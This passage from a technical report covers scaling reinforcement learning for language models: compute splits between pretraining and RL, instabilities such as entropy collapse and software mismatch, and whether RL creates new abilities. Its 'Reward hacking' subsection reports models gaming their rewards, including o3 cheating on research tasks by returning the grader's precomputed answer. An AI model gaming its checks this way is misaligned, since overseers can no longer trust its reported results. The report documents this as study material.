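L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute spent on RL. The function f gives the pass rate after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pretraining enters the law twice. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the researchers fitted

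$$f(L) = 0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}$$

so lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted pass rate after RL from 14% to 24%. Pretraining also makes the RL curve steeper. For each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens, the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute grew by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on which model size the researchers left out of the fit. A larger model also had a steeper curve, but the effect was weaker.

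The smallest models could train long enough to approach a ceiling. Among the ten runs with 20 million parameters, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and it was higher when pretraining loss was lower. So pretraining partly determines the ceiling that researchers measure for RL.

Shen and colleagues could use the joint law to search for the best way to split any compute budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little when it starts from a weak model, but RL's share should increase as the budget grows. In the actual runs with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget grew. When model size could also grow with the budget, the best share under the law was about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, and about 28% where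 the 680-million-parameter model was.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether RL scales worse. In chess, the best share for RL grew with the budget, whereas it would have shrunk if returns to RL fell faster than returns to pretraining. The exact percentages matter less than the trend, since a fairly wide range of shares gave nearly the same pass rate. The shares are measured in operations, and RL would take up a larger share of GPU-hours because generating rollouts is slow.

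RL had one advantage in this comparison because it trained the models on puzzles, the same kind of task used in the test, while pretraining used ordinary games. Developers use RL this way in practice, but the result covers only skill at a chosen task and doesn't show which method better improves abilities that nobody targeted.

The result also depends on the metric. In the smallest model, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL and then more slowly. In the three larger models, it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, so spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more. A developer who needs the first answer to be right should therefore move compute towards RL as the budget grows, but one who can check 16 answers and keep the best has much less reason to do so.

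### Which moves RL promotes

Chess also makes it possible to see why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 does not. Before and during RL, Shen and colleagues calculated how likely a 50-million-parameter model was to choose each legal move in a position, averaging over 128 samples of its reasoning.

A simple explanation would be that RL sharpens the model's existing preferences. In that case, the new probabilities would be a power of the old ones:

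$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

Here a is a move, s is the position and α is greater than 1, so likely moves become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. On average, RL sharpened the choices. But a single power fitted the changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting α differed widely between positions. After 750 steps, α was between 1.1 and 2.8 for the middle half of positions.

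The researchers therefore sorted the changes into types. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model had preferred from the start. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. By the end of RL, the correct move had become the most likely, though another wrong move also kept a large share.

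When RL makes some problems easier for a model and others harder, pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls in the same training run. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving one puzzle from 30% to 80% and lowers the chance of solving another from 5% to 1%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 40.5%. The model was already almost certain to solve the first puzzle within 16 attempts, but its chance of solving the second within 16 attempts drops from 56% to 15%, so average pass@16 falls from 78% to 57%. Whether such changes amount to new abilities is a separate dispute.

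During RL, the models came to consider a wider range of moves in their reasoning, propose better ones and more often choose the best move they had considered, but they did not look further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, the 50-million-parameter model rarely found the full solution to problems that required four correct moves.

### How far the chess results extend

To check whether the pattern was peculiar to chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, gave each the same SFT and applied up to 3,000 steps of RL on maths problems. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher pass@1 after RL, and models with more pretraining improved faster. This supports both parts of the joint law. But they tested only one model size and didn't calculate the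 best share for RL, so the rise in that share from 20% to 28% has been shown only for chess.

That share could be different for language models. In the chess pretraining runs, the part of the loss that depends on data fell with an exponent of 0.68, compared with 0.28 in the law by Hoffmann and colleagues for language models. The benefit of extra data therefore runs out much sooner in chess, which would favor moving compute to RL earlier, while pretraining may stay worthwhile for longer with language. Chess puzzles also have one correct solution and a perfect check, which many tasks for language models lack.

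Shen and colleagues also applied their law only to budgets of up to 10²¹ operations, whereas Ord's estimates of GPT-4's size and training data imply about 6 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining, or 60,000 times as many. Even a small extrapolation made the law less accurate. When Shen and colleagues left out one of the three smaller model sizes and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. When they left out the largest, the error was 4.8 points, although that model was only 3.4 times larger than the next largest. The straight-line fit must also fail eventually, because a pass rate can't keep rising by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

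The direction of the result is more useful to a frontier laboratory than the number, because nobody can determine the right share for a frontier model from these curves. Good pretraining makes RL more productive, so a laboratory that greatly improves its base models has a reason to spend more on RL too.

### RL inside pretraining

So far, RL has come after pretraining. Some researchers bring it into pretraining, where it could use ordinary text instead of a limited supply of problems. Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, has a model reason before it predicts the next token of a text and rewards it if the prediction is right. RLP, a method from Nvidia, measures how much the reasoning helped:

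$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here c is the reasoning the model wrote before predicting the true token x_t. The reward is positive if the reasoning made the true token more likely. Unlike a pass/fail grade, the reward can take many values, so better reasoning can get a higher reward than worse reasoning even when the model is far from certain of the right token.

Both methods get automatic rewards from any text, which removes the shortage of verifiable tasks, but they use far more compute per token of text. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each prediction, it has to generate all 500 to learn from one token of text. This kind of RL therefore makes most sense where reasoning greatly improves the prediction, as it might for the result of a calculation, and little sense for the next word of a stock phrase.

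A different approach keeps the usual maths problems but starts RL early. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints throughout. They compared RL alone, SFT alone and SFT followed by RL, starting from each checkpoint.

RL began to work surprisingly early in training. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the school-level problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, and RL raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone, which showed the model no worked solutions, did about as well as SFT followed by RL. However, some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores for those checkpoints come from the runs that succeeded.

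RL gave a higher pass@1 than SFT when one worked solution was available per problem, but SFT alone gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL when there were about 23. Prediction can therefore produce a wider range of correct answers when there are enough good examples, but such examples are expensive.

On the harder, competition-level MATH dataset, RL from the original checkpoints did worse than SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four times as many parameters, pretrained on the same data, scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the small model's pretraining made the gain much larger, and RL then matched SFT. Tan and colleagues found that RL was more efficient in larger models, but their models came from a family with far more pretraining. Both results would make sense if a larger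 model helps RL mainly when it has been trained on enough relevant data.

These experiments also suggest that SFT may be partly responsible for the flat pass@16 in chess, where every RL run started from a model already trained with SFT. On GSM8K, RL after SFT raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint raised both. SFT also reduced average scores on six tests unrelated to maths by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left them almost unchanged.

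Early RL can work without being a good use of compute. Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, without fixing the total budget. In the chess experiments, which did fix the budget, starting RL early from a weak model usually gave worse results than more pretraining. A laboratory might still mix SFT and RL. In their last experiment, Bansal and colleagues averaged an SFT update and an RL update at each step, so the model learned from both worked solutions and its own attempts. At every checkpoint, this gave a higher pass@32 than any other method that used one worked solution per problem, including SFT followed by RL.

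## Training instability and its remedies

RL runs produce smooth scaling curves only if they stay stable. Khatri and colleagues first compared design choices over 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. When a run becomes unstable, the model's reward falls, sometimes almost to zero, and more compute may not restore it.

RL is more fragile than prediction because the model produces its own training data. In pretraining, a bad update makes the model worse but doesn't change the next batch of text, which pushes the model back towards good predictions. In RL, a bad update also changes the data used for the next update, so a small error can grow with each round.

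### Runaway value estimates

Agents that estimate values have a feedback loop of their own, because methods such as Q-learning learn partly from their own estimates. RL researchers call this bootstrapping. Learning can become unstable when an algorithm combines bootstrapping, a neural network (in which changing one estimate also changes others) and data collected by a different policy, a combination known as the deadly triad. Unlike next-token prediction, bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the instability to the lack of one.

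van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the problem with two states and a single weight w. The estimated value of the first state is w, and the estimated value of the second, which follows it, is 2w. Every reward is zero, so the correct w is zero. If training updates only the first state, it moves w towards the discounted value of the second:

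$$\Delta w \propto \gamma(2w) - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

γ is the discount factor for future rewards. If γ is above 1/2, any nonzero w keeps growing, because raising the first estimate raises the second by twice as much, which moves the target further away.

To see how often this happens in practice, the researchers trained variants of DeepMind's Atari agent on 57 games, with 336 combinations of settings. No true value in these games could exceed 100, but the estimates did in 61% of the Q-learning runs. They often passed a million before coming back down, though they never grew without limit. Agents with unrealistic estimates usually played worse.

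Adding up ten real rewards instead of one before relying on an estimate cut the share of Q-learning runs with impossible values from 94% to 21%. Double Q-learning, which takes its targets from an older copy of the network and corrects a tendency to overestimate, brought the share down to about 10%. Plain Q-learning produced impossible values in 67% of runs with larger networks and 53% with small ones, although the best scores also came from larger networks.

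A later remedy replaces the squared-error loss usually used to train value networks with a classification loss. Under squared error, a wildly wrong target causes a very large update. With a classification loss, the range of possible returns is divided into bins, and the network learns to put a probability on each one. The loss is cross-entropy, as in next-token prediction, so the gradient on each bin's score is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1 in size. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested this in Atari games, chess, robotic manipulation and Wordle, and reported better performance and scaling.

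### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An RL agent's targets keep changing, and a network that has adapted to many old targets may fit new ones poorly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists symptoms including units that always output zero and weights that keep growing. It also describes an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which excessive training on an agent's first 100 steps of experience hurt its performance for hundreds of thousands of later steps.

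The precise cause is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). Some remedies periodically reset the network, and others change its architecture. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) introduces SimbaV2, an architecture that uses normalisation to stop the weights from growing. SimbaV2 keeps each layer's weights on a sphere of fixed radius and uses a separate learned vector to set the scale of the output (*Momba*, 2026). It also predicts values in bins. It kept improving with larger networks and more compute, and it achieved the best results to date on a set of 57 control tasks.

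Combining these remedies can work worse than using one alone. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than lost plasticity.

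### Skills that hold each other back

A simple calculation shows why RL is prone to ray interference, in which progress on one skill suppresses learning of another. Suppose an agent succeeds at a skill with probability p, and a single weight controls p through a logistic function. The table compares how strongly RL and prediction update that weight, assuming prediction has a correct example to copy.

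| Chance of success, p | RL gradient, p(1 − p) | Prediction gradient, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Self-supervised prediction produces the largest updates for the skill the model is worst at, whereas RL produces almost none for it. If two skills share weights during RL, the one that already works some of the time dominates the updates, even when those updates harm the other. The weaker skill may start to improve only when the stronger one has almost stopped improving, so overall progress stalls between the two periods of improvement.

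Ray interference may be why agents in Craftax stopped fighting, and why the language model that Cheng and colleagues trained got worse at some problems as it improved at others. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind still leave algorithms that resist it to future research.

### Entropy collapse

A language model's entropy measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. RL makes rewarded choices more likely, so entropy tends to fall. Some of that is desirable, but if entropy falls too far, all the attempts at a question come out nearly the same and there is no difference in reward to learn from. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve during training:

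$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and data. At zero entropy, R equals b − a, so a model that uses up its entropy reaches a ceiling, however much compute remains.

Clipping, a common safeguard, can speed up entropy collapse. Many RL algorithms ignore a token once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the model generated the rollout. A token with a probability of 0.8 can then rise to 0.96 before the limit applies, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so promising but unlikely tokens gain probability slowly. Developers now often raise the upper limit to 27% or 28% and leave the lower one at 20%. Khatri and colleagues describe this asymmetric clipping as a default way to avoid entropy collapse.

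### Two versions of the same model

Entropy can also collapse because of a small numerical mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by computing the model's last layer at higher precision. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the generating software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

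To isolate the effect, the researchers built a generator called VeXact that matches the training software exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with VeXact and with vLLM, a standard generator. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574, then fell after step 280 and ended at 0.255. With VeXact, it rose steadily to 0.753. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the mismatch between vLLM and the training software alone caused the breakdown.

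Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such small errors can do so much damage. Suppose every attempt earned a reward of 1. The model would have nothing to learn, and if the two pieces of software matched, the average update would be zero. When they don't match, the average update for a token splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

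Here q is the generating software's distribution over tokens, s is the gradient of a token's log-probability in the training software, and s̄ is the average of s under q. The signal depends on which tokens led to reward. The drift pulls the model towards the generating software's version of the model, whether or not that version is better. Developers then copy the new weights into the generating software, which distorts them in the same way, so the target moves and the model never reaches it.

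SFT tolerates much larger mismatches, because a model can learn from text that a different model wrote. To test why, Marek and Ryabinin trained models by rewarding successes and ignoring failures. Training on a fixed set of rollouts was stable, but training on fresh rollouts from a slightly altered copy of the model was the least stable of the online setups they tried. This is good evidence that the feedback loop, not the size of the mismatch, makes RL fragile.

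### Fixing the numbers

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple switch from BF16, the 16-bit number format most developers use for training, to the older FP16 format. BF16 covers a huge range but is imprecise. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with 1.001 in FP16. The switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

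Qi and colleagues tested the switch from BF16 to FP16 on 1,460 maths problems that the starting model solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound RL method should eventually solve nearly all of them. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm running in BF16 peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only BF16 correction that stayed stable reached 95%, while FP16 reached 99%. FP16 also helped in larger models, although Qi and colleagues warn that its narrow range could cause trouble in extremely large ones.

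Precision may not be the whole explanation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training and is tied to noise in the gradient. It proposes lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer, which tends to happen before a run becomes unstable. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the drift directly. They used a deliberately harsh test in which the generating software stored its numbers in only 4 to 8 bits. Their method reached 30% training accuracy, the best existing correction reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

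### Stale rollouts and mixture-of-experts models

The two versions of the model also differ when rollouts are old. This happens because developers often keep updating the model while it finishes earlier rollouts, or make several updates from one batch. A moderate delay does little harm. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let training run up to eight updates ahead of generation.

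Developers usually correct for stale rollouts by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. But the reward is for the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 10,000-token answer becomes 0.01% more likely, the answer becomes 2.7 times as likely, while adding up the changes gives a factor of 2. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that token-level weighting relies on this kind of approximation, so it works only when the model being trained stays close to the version that generated the answers.

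Mixture-of-experts models make that harder. For each token, such a model uses only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, and a small change can switch which ones it uses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that a single RL update changed about 10% of the experts that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model used for the same text. Their method, GSPO, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

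$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios over an answer y with |y| tokens. If half the tokens become 1.1 times as likely and the other half become less likely by that factor, the ratio for the answer is 1, whereas GRPO weights the tokens by 1.1 and 0.91. The model trained stably with GSPO and learned faster than with GRPO, even though GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens for having changed too much. Alibaba's Qwen team used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models. In independent tests on a model without experts, Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, though CISPO did slightly better late in training.

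The Qwen team's later study, by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, returned to token ratios and used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to test remedies on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With one update per batch, the most stable method was a simple policy gradient with a correction for the software mismatch. Removing that correction caused a rapid collapse and a sharp drop in entropy. With two or four updates per batch, stable training also required clipping and Routing Replay, which records the experts the model used earlier and reuses them during the update. Training collapsed early if either was missing.

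The two groups disagree about clipping. The Qwen researchers warn that CISPO can be unstable because it never drops a token's gradient, but Khatri and colleagues used it for runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A remedy that works with one model and software setup may therefore need retesting with another.

### Reward hacking

A run can be numerically stable and still fail if the model learns to score well without doing the task. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this depends on the amount of optimisation. They used one large reward model as the true judge, trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The true reward followed

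$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where d measures how far RL had moved the model from its starting point. The true reward rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls, while the score from the imitation continues to rise. Beyond the peak, more RL compute makes the model worse. Larger reward models reduced the problem.

Automatic checks are harder to fool, but models can still exploit them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed. On a broader set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7% of attempts. It suspected the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could see their scoring code. These figures describe a finished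 model, so they don't show whether longer training made the cheating more common.

### When pretraining goes wrong

Pretraining can be unstable too. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports about 20 sudden jumps in the loss while Google trained its 540-billion-parameter model. Each time, the researchers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The same batches caused no jump when they trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the text alone was not the cause.

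Developers have since made pretraining more reliable. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens without any rollbacks. BF16, the format that causes trouble in RL, helped make pretraining stable because its wide range prevents small gradients from rounding to zero.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint also seems to work less well in RL. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that they often couldn't reverse a collapse under GRPO, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings or the training questions. This evidence comes from one team using one algorithm, but such a collapse is a much worse failure than the jumps in PaLM's loss.

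### What engineering can fix

The software mismatch, unstable expert choices and most runaway value estimates now have remedies that work, though they require more compute. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, generating rollouts in 32-bit precision stabilised BF16 training but made generation nearly three times slower. Some corrections need an extra pass through the model, which the same researchers estimate adds about 25% to training compute. This extra compute shifts RL's scaling curve to the right without necessarily making it flatter. In experiments by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, stabilised runs reached similar peak scores whether they made one update per batch or several, and whichever of three sets of SFT data they started from.

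These remedies reduce the errors but leave the feedback loop in place. Developers who save compute with lower precision or older rollouts can trigger it again, and a small mismatch may take a long time to cause visible damage. Marek and Ryabinin think this explains why one team found 8-bit generation stable while Microsoft saw runs diverge with 16-bit generation. A method that works in a short test may therefore fail in a much longer run.

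Entropy collapse, ray interference and reward hacking arise more directly from learning on self-generated attempts. Asymmetric clipping and more rollouts can ease the first two. Reward hacking is harder to fix with better training software, because a stable run gives the model more time to find flaws in the reward. The reported score keeps rising while the model exploits them. Developers need better ways to check whether the model did the task, and these are hardest to build for the long, open-ended tasks where developers most want to use RL.

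## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Even a stable run with a sound reward may level off, and researchers disagree about what sets the limit. On one view, RL only makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Pretraining would then set the limit, and once the model gave those answers reliably, further progress would require a better base model. If RL can also build abilities the base model lacked, it can raise the limit without a better base model.

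A base language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so in principle it could produce anything an RL-trained model writes. Researchers therefore test whether the base model can find a correct answer in a practical number of attempts. They compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after RL, with k in the hundreds.

### When base models catch up

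Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by RL on maths problems. On six maths benchmarks, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on maths problems with images showed the same pattern.

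A small example shows how the curves can cross. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. RL raises the success rate to 50% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%. But the RL-trained model can never solve more than 60% of the problems, however many attempts it gets, and the base model passes that level at 46 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99%.

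The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own RL on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested the model on others that they had held out.

| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
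|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones. By step 450 the model had gone through the small training set about 29 times, so part of the drop in pass@256 may come from overfitting. After short training, the pass@256 gap between the trained and base models was close to zero. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six did on the easier MATH500 benchmark.

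The result has held up in newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 base models with RL and tested them on 120 AIME problems. RL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. The RL-trained model's lead in pass@k stayed between 8 and 10 points up to k = 64, halved at k = 128 and vanished at k = 256, where the base model scored 61.6% and the RL-trained one 61.4%. The 8-billion-parameter base model finished slightly ahead of its RL-trained version.

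Even if pretraining limits what RL can achieve, these RL runs ended far below that limit. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the RL-trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with every algorithm. A developer could therefore raise pass@1 much further with the same base model before its coverage became the limit.

### Lucky guesses and learning from a teacher

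Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability when answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time, and 1,024 guesses would include it 64% of the time. Base models also benefit more from guessing because their answers vary more. In 16 attempts at a problem, the 4-billion-parameter base model gave 9.4 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 after RL.

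Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one correct answer reached by valid reasoning. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing.

Yue and colleagues contrast RL with distillation, in which a student model learns to predict a stronger model's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, so they conclude that distillation, unlike RL, adds reasoning patterns. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason partly through RL, and it started from a far larger base model. The comparison shows that a student can learn new reasoning patterns from a teacher, but not whether the teacher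 got them from pretraining or from RL.

### Tasks the base model almost never solves

When the base model scores 60% to 99% on a benchmark with enough attempts, reinforcement learning has little room to show a new ability. Yuan and colleagues therefore think the negative results come mostly from testing on tasks the base model already does fairly well. The evidence for new abilities comes from tasks the base model does badly.

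In one early example, *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with RL for much longer than usual. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the longer training expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, namely puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters. The choice of tasks also matters. Long training can't be the whole reason for the gain, since pass@256 fell as training continued in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

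Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts. Ordinary RL made no progress because there were no successes to reward.

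The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Training still stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs, but it gave the model a starting point. When they went back to rewarding only fully correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The jump need not mean that the model had a sudden insight. In the single-weight example of ray interference, the RL gradient was p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A small change in the weight changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p). The success rate therefore grows as

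$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p^2(1-p)^2$$

Raising the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% takes about eight times as long as raising it from 1% to 50%. A developer who stopped during the plateau would conclude that RL had failed. O'Neill pointed out, in the conversation that 张 reports, that averaging hides these jumps. The pass rate on a single task may rise quickly from 0.5% to 90%, but the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly.

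In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a setting where they could check every step of the model's work. They pretrained a small model on puzzles that apply one rewriting rule at a time, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, where applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model reliably solved these problems within 16 attempts, even though RL used only problems from easier levels.

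After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems within the token limit by combining several rules into one valid step, which it had never seen in pretraining. The token limit exaggerates the result, since the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems with more tokens. Still, the shortcuts were new procedures, and the model reused them on other problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

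Training by prediction on the model's own successful attempts improved the model faster at first, then levelled off well below RL. A successful attempt can contain an invalid but harmless step, which prediction trains the model to repeat. RL also uses the failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a bad step appears in 3 of the successes and 11 of the failures. Prediction uses only the successes, so it trains the model to keep taking that step about three-quarters of the time. With DeepSeek's weights of about 1.7 for a success and −0.6 for a failure, the 11 failures outweigh the 3 successes, so RL makes the step less likely.

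### Combining skills the model already has

New abilities may often come from combining old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this using made-up functions that transform strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g turns that into "cbaa". The model first learned each function separately through prediction. RL then rewarded it for working out the result of applying one function after another.

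The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. This is some of the clearest evidence that RL can teach something that prediction doesn't, though it comes only from an artificial task.

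In the same experiments, a model that practised only single functions with RL got better at them but couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in maths, where models that had mastered two skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues likewise found that their models did much better on harder and recombined versions of a task than on versions that required an unconventional approach.

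Training on combinations seems to help in ordinary maths too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

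However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL couldn't teach models to combine skills from scratch. The models had to solve chains of three to five algebra problems. When SFT had included chains of two, RL extended this ability to longer chains. When SFT had covered only single problems, RL brought no improvement, even though the models had all the individual skills they needed.

The difference may arise from how often a model succeeds by chance. Suppose a model that has never practised combining skills links two parts correctly 10% of the time. It will solve a two-part chain about once in ten attempts, which is often enough for RL to learn from. A five-part chain has four links, so the model will solve it only about once in 10,000 attempts. RL could then fail if training starts with long chains but succeed if it starts with short ones.

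In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) turns this idea into a way to predict what RL will do, based on how often the base model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately.

| Complete solutions | Individual steps | What RL can be expected to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly common | Reliable | Make existing solutions more likely |
| Very rare | Reliable | Teach new combinations if some attempts succeed, otherwise fail |
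| Very rare | Unreliable | Fail until other training supplies the missing skills |

Qu's experiments with three small models support the middle row of the table. Models that could perform every step reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for RL to start working. These results agree with the theory of coverage and with the chess experiments, where RL mostly made familiar moves more likely on easy puzzles but sometimes brought out very unlikely moves on hard ones.

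### Getting RL's gains without training

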